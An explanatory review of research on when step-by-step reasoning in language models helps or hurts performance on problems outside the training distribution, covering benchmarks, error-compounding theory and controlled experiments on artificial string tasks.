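# When step-by-step reasoning helps or harms generalization outside the training distribution

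## Explicit reasoning, direct answers and distribution shift

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a question, it can answer immediately or write out intermediate steps first. Suppose the question is how many pens Maria has left if she buys 4 packs of 12 and gives 9 pens away. The direct answer is "39". An answer in steps is "4 packs of 12 make 48 pens, and 48 minus 9 is 39, so she has 39 left." Every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the 48 is already in the input when the model does the subtraction. Without the written steps, the network has to carry out both operations internally before it outputs its first token.

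On sums like this, the steps usually help. Their effect is much less clear when a problem differs from those in the training data. They can turn an unfamiliar problem into a series of familiar ones, but an early slip in a long chain can spoil everything after it, and people, at least, do worse at some tasks when they put their reasons into words. The question also matters for safety, because developers read a model's written steps to monitor its behaviour. The steps are useful for that only to the extent that they are faithful, meaning that they reflect what actually produced the answer.

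### Steps by prompting and steps by training

Explicit reasoning means writing out intermediate steps before the final answer. Most of the literature calls this chain of thought (CoT). The written steps are the reasoning trace. Direct answering means giving the final answer without writing out steps first.

The older way to get a reasoning trace is to ask for one in the prompt. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) used instructions such as "think step by step" in one condition and "immediately generate the answer" in the other. They also tracked where the answer appeared in the output, to check that the models answered directly when told to. Such prompts do not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

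A reasoning model writes long traces by default because its developers trained it to, usually with reinforcement learning. They have the model attempt problems with checkable answers many times, then adjust its weights to make attempts that end in a correct answer more likely. According to a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, the dominant method is to have the model imitate worked examples before reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning alone was slow and produced unstructured traces that mixed languages.

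The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Reinforcement learning on only 3,995 problems raised the largest model's score on AIME 2024, a 30-question American mathematics competition, from 70.1 to 85.1 per cent over 170 training steps. A later stage taught the same model to answer without a reasoning trace. Training examples carried a flag, and those flagged "no think" had an empty block in place of the trace. Users can therefore switch "thinking", as developers call it, on or off, or give it a budget of tokens. When the trace reaches the budget, the software stops it and inserts an instruction to answer from the reasoning so far.

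### What counts as out of distribution

The training distribution is the range and relative frequency of the examples used in training. A distribution shift is a difference between this distribution and that of the problems a model is given in use. Researchers call problems from the shifted distribution out-of-distribution, or OOD. *LUNA* (2023), a framework for analysing language models, gives the usual formal definition, in which a shift is a change in p(x), how often each input x occurs, or in p(y|x), which answer y is right for a given input.

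The pen problem can shift in quite different ways:

- A new combination of known steps: the training data had problems that only multiply and problems that only subtract, and the new one needs both. Success here is compositional generalization.
- A longer problem: Maria makes twenty purchases and gifts, and no training problem had more than five.
- A changed wording: the same sum arrives as an entry on a customs form, or full of typing errors.
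- An unknown operation: the problem introduces a symbol, say a ◇ b for "double a and take away b", that never occurred in training.
- A cue that stops being predictive: in training, the word "left" always went with subtraction. Now Maria has 39 pens left after giving away 9, and the question is how many she had before. Subtracting gives 30, and the right answer is 48.

Subtracting whenever "left" appears is a heuristic, a simple rule that usually works on familiar data and can fail elsewhere, and "left" is a spurious cue. Here the link between the answer and that one word has changed, while the right answer to each full problem has stayed the same. p(y|x) itself changes in an example from *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, in which a word that once marked negative opinions becomes slang for something good. Shifts in experiments are often smaller than any of these. *Internal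 Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) includes a mathematics question with a fifth option that reads "The correct answer is A", when the correct answer is D.

All this requires knowing what was in the training data, which nobody fully does for a model trained on much of the internet. Developers often keep the data private, and when they don't, there is too much of it to inspect. One workaround is to test on material published after the model's training ended, but *LUNA* notes that such tests soon go out of date as newer models are trained.

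A test question can also pass a search for copies in the training data and still be close to something the model has practised. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the entire post-training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for semantic duplicates, which have the same content as a test question but are worded so differently that standard filters miss them. When they trained models on such duplicates, scores rose on other questions from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. Training on items that merely resembled the test questions produced no such rise.

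Researchers can know what lies outside the training distribution if they train a small model from scratch on text they control. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this with TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain almost no typing errors. Adding one error to each of a chosen share of the words then creates a shift of known size. The drawback is that the model is far simpler than the models people use in practice. With large models, calling something "out-of-distribution" is nearly always a judgement that it was probably rare in training.

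### Three comparisons

Researchers study the effect of explicit reasoning by running the same model with reasoning on and off, comparing short traces with long ones, or comparing a reasoning model with a different, non-reasoning model. These comparisons are often confused, though they measure different things.

Comparing the same model with reasoning switched on and off gives the best available evidence on the effect of the steps themselves, because the weights stay fixed and any difference comes from how the model is run. However, models often still reason when the setting is off. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), an automated judge found reasoning within the answer in 92 to 100 per cent of the "no think" outputs of three Qwen3 models on mathematics and science questions.

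Much of the measured gap between thinking on and off seems to depend on how much reasoning the "off" setting leaves in. In *HRBench*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six hybrid models on five mathematics, science and coding benchmarks, with full thinking and with thinking off or at its minimum. Two of the models wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens on average in the lower setting, and full thinking raised their accuracy by 11.9 and 24.5 points. The other four still wrote between 1,700 and 14,000 tokens in the lower setting, and the effect of full thinking on their accuracy ranged from a loss of 6.9 points to a gain of 3.7. The six models also differ in other ways, so these results can't settle the matter.

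The settings also vary between providers. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) concedes that its "instant" condition is more accurately minimal thinking. And a reasoning model with thinking off is not the model as it was before reasoning training, a point that *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) makes about Claude, so the switch cannot show what that training did to the weights. It can even reverse the verdict on a round of training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that, after further reinforcement learning, beat its starting point by 16.7 points on AIME 2024 without thinking and fell 23.6 points short of it with thinking. (On a 30-question exam, 16.7 points is five questions.)

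To get true direct answers, researchers have to stop models from writing out reasoning first. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, did this with prompts and constraints on the output format for 14 models on 43 benchmarks. GPT-5.5, the strongest, reached 50 per cent success on questions that take a person about three minutes. That time has doubled roughly every year since 2019, with a wide margin of error. Models therefore still perform computation when they answer directly. The three-minute figure may be too low, because a forced short answer may itself be out-of-distribution for a model trained to write long traces.

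Comparing short traces with long ones can show whether more reasoning helps a model that already reasons, but not whether the model should reason at all. The experimenter has to set the length, through an effort level or a token budget, because a model's own long and short traces come from different kinds of problems. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that trace length often reflects how close a problem lies to the training data rather than how much computation it needs, so sorting traces by length would confound a study of distribution shift. Comparing trace lengths can also give different results from comparing reasoning on with reasoning off. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that turning thinking on raised accuracy on factual questions for most models, but its main result was that scaling thinking up further was not effective.

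Comparing a reasoning model with a different non-reasoning model shows which does better, but not much about why. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) lists three possible causes of such a gap: more exposure to benchmark material, more computation per answer, or abilities gained through reinforcement learning. Outsiders often can't tell which non-reasoning model is the right one to compare. For example, Epoch AI's *quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares OpenAI's o3 with GPT-4o, though it notes that o3 may well be based on GPT-4.1.

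Comparing reasoning models with chat models can mislead about the effect of reasoning. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports that reasoning models looked clearly worse than chat models on a behavioural quality it labels "warm restraint". But when the researchers switched reasoning on and off in 11 models, reasoning made none significantly worse and three significantly better, so the deficit came from the particular models being compared.

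To compare models that reason with models that answer directly, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, trained both kinds. They had one teacher model answer the same prompts with and without reasoning, then trained identical student models on one set of answers or the other. On open-ended and mathematical tasks, 3-billion-parameter students trained on the reasoning traces matched or came close to 14-billion-parameter students trained on plain answers. The benefit was inconsistent on general multiple-choice questions. This design measures the combined effect of learning from traces and writing them.

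### The average effect

Sprague and colleagues still provide the standard baseline for prompted chain of thought. They reviewed 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared it with direct answering, in a total of 1,218 comparisons. Chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking objects through a series of moves), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, accuracy rose from 56.1 to 56.8 per cent. Sprague and colleagues don't count that small gain in favour of chain of thought, since the written steps also use more computation.

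Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. In one well-known result, as much as 95 per cent of the total gain from chain of thought on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. On the rest, direct answers were about as good. The equals sign is a rough marker, and because it can come from the model's own output, it partly sorts questions by how the model approached them. But a further experiment supports the same conclusion. When the models wrote a formal plan, such as a short program, and then gave the answer directly from it, they missed most of the gain. Most of it came from carrying out the plan step by step, which an ordinary program interpreter usually did even better.

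These results come from models that predate the widespread use of reasoning models, and they group tasks by type rather than by distance from the training data. They have held up for prompted reasoning. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found average gains of about 60 points on two mathematics benchmarks and 3.2 points on MMLU.

With reasoning models the gains spread further. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives scores for its largest model in both modes on 23 benchmarks, and thinking raised 22 of them. A selection:

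| Benchmark | Content | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 24.7 | 81.5 |
| ZebraLogic | logic puzzles | 37.7 | 80.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 35.3 | 70.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 62.9 | 71.1 |
| MMLU-Redux | exam questions, many subjects | 89.2 | 92.7 |
| IFEval | following precise instructions | 83.2 | 83.4 |
| Arena-Hard | open-ended requests | 96.1 | 95.6 |

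The order largely matches what the 2024 results would predict, although science gains more than those results suggest. Factual questions fit them less well. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* reports that thinking improved GPT-5's accuracy by 21.3 per cent on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and by 50.3 per cent on FRAMES, whose questions require connecting several facts. Newer models also gain on specialist classification. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), which has models sort astronomical observations into five classes, thinking added 7 to 12 points for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and a large Qwen3.5 model.

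The measured average gain from step-by-step reasoning depends heavily on how the tasks were chosen. In *OptimalThinkingBench*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) report that thinking raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 97.4 to 99.3 per cent on simple questions and from 32.1 to 58.3 per cent on hard ones. But most of the hard tasks were chosen because a small thinking model had beaten a much larger non-thinking one on them by more than 10 points.

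Reasoning can also make models worse at some tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared prompted reasoning with direct answers of about one token in two small models on 25 tasks. Reasoning raised the models' average scores by 23 and 25 points, and raised one model's score on grade-school word problems from 9 to 85 per cent. But both models got worse at recommending films and at spotting humorous misspellings of names. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on single characters, reasoning made almost no difference to one recent model on four tasks it already did almost perfectly, and made another model worse at recognising palindromes.

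## Why written steps can reach unfamiliar problems, and how their errors spread

Writing out steps gives a model no new information about the world, yet it often improves the answer. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) attribute this to how training data are organised. Each text mostly covers a few closely related things. A Wikipedia page about a country names its capital, and a page about a city describes its climate, but the page about France typically doesn't cover the weather in Paris. A model trained on such pages has seen few direct links between France and the climate of Paris. Asked about the climate of France's capital, it can first write that the capital is Paris, then use the link between Paris and its climate, which it has seen many times.

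### Chaining relationships learned in pairs

The mathematical version is a chain of variables, Y1, Y2, Y3, ..., in which each depends only on the one before it. The training data contain only pairs of neighbouring variables. The model must then estimate one variable from another that never appeared with it in training, such as Y3 from Y1.

Suppose every variable is 0 or 1, with both values equally common, and each variable matches its neighbour 90 per cent of the time. If Y1 is 1, then Y3 is also 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The second product covers the case where Y2 is 0. No training example contains both Y1 and Y3, and Prystawski and colleagues prove that under their assumptions the direct estimate is therefore uniform, here 0.5. Those assumptions include a penalty that pulls every estimate towards uniform, so the model also underestimates how often neighbours match,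 say as 0.8 instead of 0.9. Going through Y2 then gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is still wrong but much closer to 0.82 than the direct estimate is.

In general, the average of the chained estimate over many chains is λ times the true probability plus (1 − λ) times the uniform guess, where λ is between 0 and 1. Its squared error is therefore (1 − λ)² times that of the direct estimate. Prystawski and colleagues call the difference between the two squared errors the "reasoning gap".

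They then looked for the gap in small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They built ten networks, each with 100 two-valued variables and more complex dependencies than a simple row, and trained one model from scratch on each. Each training example showed one variable and others within a few links of it, with a fifth of them left out at random. Some strongly related pairs never appeared together, and the researchers tested whether the model could estimate one member of such a pair from the other. The model either gave its estimate immediately or first generated values for other variables, in which case the researchers averaged over ten traces.

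Intermediate variables clearly improved the estimates, and the model did about as well choosing them itself as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. Irrelevant intermediate variables did not help. The benefit depended on the training data:

- When the examples showed nearly all the variables at once, steps brought no substantial gain.
- When the researchers grouped the variables by the links of a different network, those that appeared together mostly had little influence on each other. The model then had no reliable links to chain, and its estimates stayed close to how common each value was overall.
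- When a pair had appeared together in local training data, the direct estimate was already almost perfect.

A model trained on local data and using steps also needed less training, closely matching the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens. A model that estimated the probabilities directly needed over three times as much training to do equally well, even though it saw nearly complete examples that included the tested pairs.

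The experiment supports the explanation well because it changes the training data but keeps the type of model fixed. However, the researchers chose networks with strong dependencies, since weak ones leave little to infer between distant variables. Single traces were also noisy, and the error fell only when the researchers averaged several, which a user reading one trace can't do.

### Longer chains than any in training

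Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) apply a similar idea to length in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*. Suppose a model can choose each next token using only the last few. Each short run of tokens is then like a junction in a city, each permissible next token is a street to another junction, and a reasoning trace is a route. A model that has learned all the permissible next tokens can write traces it was never shown, including much longer ones, just as a driver who knows all the streets can follow new routes.

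There are far fewer streets than routes. With E streets, covering all but a share ε of the possible routes takes at most E/ε example routes on average. In tests on artificial data, some transformers learned more than 95 per cent of the routes from as little as a hundred-billionth of them. But when researchers disguised the local structure by relabelling the tokens differently at different positions, the models needed many more examples, as if they had not found it.

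A model can make a problem local by writing down the current state, meaning everything the remaining steps depend on. Nadgir and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. Some versions wrote out the new equation after every operation, some less often and some never. Writing it more often gave higher accuracy from fewer examples. The version that listed its operations but never wrote the new equation was no better than a model that answered directly.

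Writing out equations more often also made the model less able to recover from random operations. The researchers gave each operation a 20 per cent chance of being replaced with a random one, such as adding 5 to both sides, which a careful solver can undo. The version that wrote every equation then solved 333 problems, against 473 for the version that wrote none. Working from the latest written state lets a model continue on unfamiliar problems, but the model also carries forward any mistake in that state.

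Written steps also add serial computation, which can help even where the training data have no gaps. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of sequential operations before its first output token, however long the problem is. Each written token brings another pass through the layers, with the earlier results now in the input. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) gives the example of tracking whether a switch is on or off through a series of flips, where the number of written steps can grow with the number of flips. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) summarises the effect in terms of complexity theory. Without steps, transformers are limited to a class called TC⁰, roughly what circuits of fixed depth can compute, and with steps they can compute everything computable in polynomial time. This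 result is about what some setting of the weights could compute. Training may not find that setting, and the model still has to get the steps right.

### Splitting the risk into benefit and cost

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, use one inequality to describe both how written steps can reach unfamiliar problems and how their errors spread. They treat a chain of thought as a series of smaller questions, each with its own answer. The answer map, f, gives the model's direct answer to any question, and the map g gives the correct answer. The chain rule is the procedure that produces each new question from the original problem and all earlier questions and answers.

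Their example is 7·26, for a model that has practised only one-digit multiplication, multiplication by 10 and addition. The chain rule produces four questions:

1. 7·2 = 14
2. 10·14 = 140
3. 7·6 = 42
4. 140 + 42 = 182

The original problem lies outside the training distribution, but each of the four questions is of a kind the model has practised.

The reasoning risk is the average loss when the model works through the whole chain:

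R(f, g) = E[ℓ(A_f(X), g(X))]

Here X is a problem from the test distribution and g(X) is its correct answer. A_f(X) is the answer to the last question in the chain when the model has answered every question itself. The loss ℓ measures how bad a wrong answer is, for instance by its distance from the right one, and E is the average over test problems. Zhang and colleagues show that

R(f, g) ≤ E[ℓ(f(Q_f), f(Q_g))] + E[ℓ(f(Q_g), g(Q_g))]

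Q_f is the last question the model reaches through its own answers. Q_g is the last question it would have reached if all the earlier answers had been correct, which is 140 + 42 in the example. The inequality holds because a detour can't be shorter than the direct route, so the distance from the model's answer, f(Q_f), to the correct answer is at most the distance from f(Q_f) to f(Q_g) plus the distance from f(Q_g) to the correct answer.

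The expression E[ℓ(f(Q_g), g(Q_g))] is the oracle-trajectory risk. It measures how well the model answers the last question when an oracle, meaning a source of correct answers, has done every earlier step. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a domain adaptation problem, the study of how models trained on one distribution perform on another. Standard results bound this risk by the sum of the error on the training distribution, the discrepancy between the training questions and the last questions of the chains, and a term that doesn't depend on f. Steps therefore help when they turn unfamiliar problems into questions that resemble the training data.

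The trajectory-mismatch risk, E[ℓ(f(Q_f), f(Q_g))], is the expected loss from following a chain that contains mistakes. Suppose the model computes 7·2 as 15. Multiplying by 10 gives 150, and the final sum is 150 + 42 = 192. The addition is right, so the oracle-trajectory risk is zero, but an error of 1 has become an error of 10. If the model instead gets 7·2 right and computes 7·6 as 43, the sum is 140 + 43 = 183, and the error remains 1. An average error rate per step does not capture this difference, because the effect of a mistake depends on whether later steps enlarge it.

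The labels "benefit" and "cost" can be slightly misleading because the oracle-trajectory risk covers only the last question. A model that adds perfectly but cannot multiply would score well on it, and its multiplication errors would count as trajectory mismatch. The chain works only if the intermediate questions are familiar too.

The inequality also assumes that the chain rule leads to the right answer whenever all its questions are answered correctly. A model that forgets to multiply by 10 gets 14 + 42 = 56 without making an arithmetic mistake. To cover such cases, Zhang and colleagues add a third term, the oracle-mismatch risk, and prove that it can be arbitrarily large even when the other two are zero. This mismatch may be the main difficulty on a truly unfamiliar problem, because nobody gives the model the right breakdown. The theory assumes the chain rule is given and does not explain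 how a model would learn it.

### How far an error can grow

Small errors stay small only if the process is stable. Zhang and colleagues call a function γ-stable if a change in its inputs changes its output by at most γ times as much. (With several inputs, the multipliers for the separate inputs may add up to at most γ.)

Their "no-free-lunch" theorem shows how large the trajectory-mismatch risk can be without stability. For any tolerance, however small, and any maximum loss, however large, there is a case in which the model's answer to every question is within that tolerance of the correct one and the oracle-trajectory risk is zero, but the trajectory-mismatch risk still reaches the maximum. Instability in any one of the answer map, the chain rule or the loss is enough, even if the other two are extremely stable.

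A chain rule is unstable if, for example, it continues one way after an even total and another way after an odd one. Getting 183 instead of 182 then sends it down the wrong branch. All-or-nothing marking is an unstable loss when answers can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. The theorem's proof constructs such cases to prove that they exist, but it doesn't show how common they are in practice.

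When all three are stable, Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound:

trajectory-mismatch risk ≤ (λφδ / 2) · α_K(φ, δ) · d(f, g)

K is the number of steps. The stability constants are λ for the loss, φ for the answer map and δ for each step of the chain rule. The largest distance between the model's answer and the correct one on any question is d(f, g). The remaining factor, α_K, is the amplification factor:

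α_K(φ, δ) = the maximum, over m from 0 to K − 2, of δ^(K−2−m) · [1 + φδ + (φδ)² + … + (φδ)^m]

If φ is at least 1 or δ is at most 1, this reduces to the plain sum 1 + φδ + (φδ)² + … + (φδ)^(K−2). The reason is that each pass through the chain multiplies the inherited error by φδ, and the model can add a fresh error every time. With φ = 2, δ = 1 and a fresh error of 1, the gap between the model's question and the correct one grows from 1 to 3, 7 and 15. Some values calculated from the formula show how differently the factor can behave:

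| Growth of the factor | φ | δ | φδ | 11 steps | 21 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 2.000 |
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Exponential | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |
| Exponential, although φδ is below 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 512 | 524,288 |

The last row is possible because a chain rule can build a new question directly from an earlier question, without using the answer. Errors then bypass the answer map, which would have shrunk them (φ = 0.25), and the gap doubles from question to question.

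Zhang and colleagues also construct an example that reaches the bound for every combination of constants, so nobody can tighten it without further assumptions. But the bound describes the worst case, and they do not estimate φ or δ for any real language model. Taken literally, d(f, g) would also be large for any model that fails on unfamiliar questions when it answers directly, including the one in the multiplication example. However, their proof uses the model's error only on the questions in the correct chain, so the bound still holds if the largest error on those questions replaces d(f, g). This version fits much better with the idea that written steps let a model reach an unfamiliar problem through familiar ones.

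### Independent errors, checks and repairs

A simpler and better-known model assumes that any mistake, whatever its size, makes the whole chain wrong. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, then a chain of n steps is right with probability pⁿ. At 99 per cent per step, a chain of 100 steps is right about 37 per cent of the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who applied it to single tokens in 2023 to argue that models that generate text one token at a time were doomed on long outputs.

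In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula to make the more optimistic point that a small gain in single-step accuracy can greatly increase the number of steps a model can complete. If p is the single-step accuracy, the model can take about ln(s)/ln(p) steps before its chance of success falls to s. For a 50 per cent chance, this gives 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 per cent.

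Both uses of the formula assume that accuracy is constant, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) notes that a chain is correct only if every step is, unless the model can backtrack and repair earlier steps. If a model with 99 per cent accuracy per step found and repaired nine in ten of its mistakes, its chance of finishing 100 steps with no remaining error would rise from 37 to about 90 per cent.

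*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes such a repair on a physics question about particle decay. The model judged its answer wrong, located the error in step 10 and tried again from there, but the new answer was also wrong. It then traced the error to step 6, where it had set up an inequality backwards, and a new chain from that step gave the right answer. This one case shows only that such a repair is possible, and it depended on the model noticing that its answer was wrong. Zhang and colleagues' bound doesn't help much here, because a rule like "start again if the check fails" is the kind of sudden branch that makes a chain rule unstable.

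Errors are also spread unevenly. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that only about 5 to 10 per cent of tokens depend on distant context, while the rest become more predictable as the text grows. If only 9 tokens in a 100-token text could go wrong, each with a 1 per cent chance, the whole text would be right 91 per cent of the time. Their model combines other people's findings, though, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured its quantities together on a single benchmark.

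One error can also make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Without written steps, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, fell from nearly perfect accuracy on the first turn to below 50 per cent within 15 turns. The researchers then replaced the conversation history with artificial histories in which they controlled the share of wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were no less prone to this, but reasoning models were not affected by earlier mistakes.

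Written steps also let models do much more within a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four additions without written steps, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100. The test gave the models the numbers and the order in which to add them, so it measured only how reliably they could carry out a plan.

### Measured limits of long exact computation

Guo and colleagues report much shorter limits on tasks that require exact tracking of a changing state. In their main test, a model must turn one arrangement of up to 16 items into another by swapping neighbours. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. Across twelve models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy with written steps fell below 50 per cent at depths between 19 and 31. GPT-4o went from 78 per cent at depth 10 to 34 per cent at depth 30.

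A constant error rate fits this decline poorly. Guo and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's error per step starts at about 2 per cent and rises by 0.1 percentage points with every step, reaching 5 per cent at step 30. With a constant 2 per cent, accuracy at depth 30 would be about 55 per cent. They also found that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that, on another state-tracking task, the model did better when it started from the state the early steps would have produced instead of working through them, so the complexity of the state alone could not explain the decline.

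Guo and colleagues attribute the limit to the transformer architecture, in which attention to the relevant state weakens as the trace grows. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the decline. Spread-out attention correlates with low accuracy, but both change with depth. Training on 5,000 ideal solutions raised accuracy by only 0.9 points, but the researchers tried this on just one model, with 8 billion parameters. The puzzles also require the model to find the right swaps, not just keep track of them, which may partly explain why the limit is so far below the 2,100 steps that GPT-5 managed with a ready-made plan. None of the test conditions had models answer directly, so the results can't show that writing steps was worse than not writing them.

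On puzzles more than 20 swaps deep, the models' accuracy ranged from 17 to 42 per cent without a program that solves the puzzles, and from 76 to 94 per cent with one. No tool could be expected to add more than this, because the program always finds the solution and the model only has to pass it the puzzle correctly.

Models can do much longer exact computations when tools handle the arithmetic and the model only has to keep track of the intermediate values. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a procedure that turns a text into a 32-character code. The model made 196 tool calls and had to copy four numbers of up to ten digits from each call to the next. A single wrong digit ruins the result. At 99 per cent accuracy per call, about 14 per cent of runs would succeed. With one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a code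 (62 per cent) got it right, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.75 per cent per call.

Another 71 runs with that provider never produced a code, some because the researchers aborted them during development. Counting all of these as failures lowers the success rate to 20 per cent. With a second provider running the same model, none of 73 runs succeeded.

Success depended most on keeping the model's earlier reasoning in its input. When Pai and Xian removed that reasoning between calls, success collapsed. Moving the same text from the model's separate reasoning channel into its ordinary messages did not help, and these runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. The model may have learned to use its reasoning only in the reasoning channel, so that moving the text was itself a distribution shift.

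## Controlled experiments with models trained on artificial tasks

Researchers who train a small model from scratch on an invented task know its training distribution exactly, so they can leave out just the combination, length or symbol they want to test. Others take a pretrained model and train it further (fine-tune it) on the invented task, which gives them control over only the last stage of training.

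Controlled experiments on artificial tasks have produced results that seem to contradict each other. In some, models that write out their steps fail almost completely on a new pairing of two operations they were trained on. In others, models trained on chains of three operations solve most chains of nine. Much of the disagreement seems to come from details of the training data that are easy to miss.

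### Two operations on strings of letters

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports the starkest failures. Its task uses two operations. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. F2 moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each query gives a string and two operation labels. For APPLE with F1 and then F2, the model should write the intermediate string NCCYR, the remaining label, F2, and the answer CCYRN.

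The researchers trained models on some pairs of operations and tested them on the same pairs or on others. An output counted as correct only if both the steps and the answer were exactly right.

| Test | Example of training pairs | Example of test pair | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pairs | F1 F1 | F1 F1 | 100 |
| New combination | F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 0.01 |
| One operation new | F1 F1 | F1 F2 | 0 |
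| Both operations new | F1 F1 | F2 F2 | 0 |

In the abstract of the version published in July 2026, Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

The two zeros are weak evidence for that, because neither a model nor a person could work out what the label F2 means without having seen it before. The new combination is a better test, because the model had been trained on both operations.

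In that test, the model almost always gave the wrong answer, even though its intermediate string was always right. This may be because it was trained only on F1 F1, F1 F2 and F2 F1, where an initial F2 is always followed by F1. The model could therefore ignore the second label after an initial F2 and still get every training example right. When the query was F2 F2, it seems to have applied F2 and then F1.

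Even the 0.01 per cent fits this explanation. Zhao and colleagues trace it to strings like ANAN, which both operations turn into NANA, so the wrong operation gives the right answer. Exactly 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings have this property, or 0.006 per cent, which rounds to the reported figure.

Models trained only on F1 F2 and tested on F2 F1 showed the reverse, getting every answer right and every intermediate string wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so a model that always does F1 first still ends up with CCYRN. Zhao and colleagues call this reasoning unfaithful. But if faithfulness means that the trace reflects what produced the answer, the trace may well have been faithful. The model apparently did F1 and then F2, as it wrote, instead of following the instructions.

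To rule out such lucky answers, the researchers added a third operation, F3, which reverses the string. Shifting and reversing a string gives a different result depending on which comes first. Models trained on one order scored zero on the other, on both steps and answers. Models trained on three of the four pairs of F2 and F3 got 7 or 9 per cent of the fourth pair right. The shortcut explains these results less well, because when F2 F2 was the missing pair, the intermediate string was right only 7 per cent of the time, although the model had been trained on F2 as a first step.

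Models generally recovered quickly after fine-tuning on data in which the missing pair made up about 0.015 per cent. If that is a share of all four-letter strings, it amounts to about 70 examples. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a patch that slightly expands the model's training distribution. But a model can't memorise hundreds of thousands of answers from 70 examples. Where it had already been trained on both operations, it may only have needed to learn that the second label matters.

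The models' failures when the letters changed are harder to explain away. They scored zero both on strings that put familiar letters in an unfamiliar order and on strings with letters they had never seen as input. Fine-tuning helped in these cases only when the new examples closely resembled the test strings.

### Other lengths and damaged queries

Models trained only on four-letter strings scored 100 per cent on strings of four letters and zero on strings of two, three, five and six. Given the five letters IGLLQ, one model answered TYYV instead of TYYDV, shortening the answer to the length of its training strings. Changing the number of operations had a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on queries with exactly two operations. Both scored 100 per cent on two operations and zero on one. On three operations, LLaMA scored zero and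 Qwen scored 0.26 per cent.

Training texts of a single length give a model no examples of length varying. When the researchers packed the texts together so that the model saw a range of lengths, it handled new lengths better. Mixing queries with different numbers of operations improved performance on the numbers included in the mix, but a larger share of one-operation queries made the model worse at two-operation queries.

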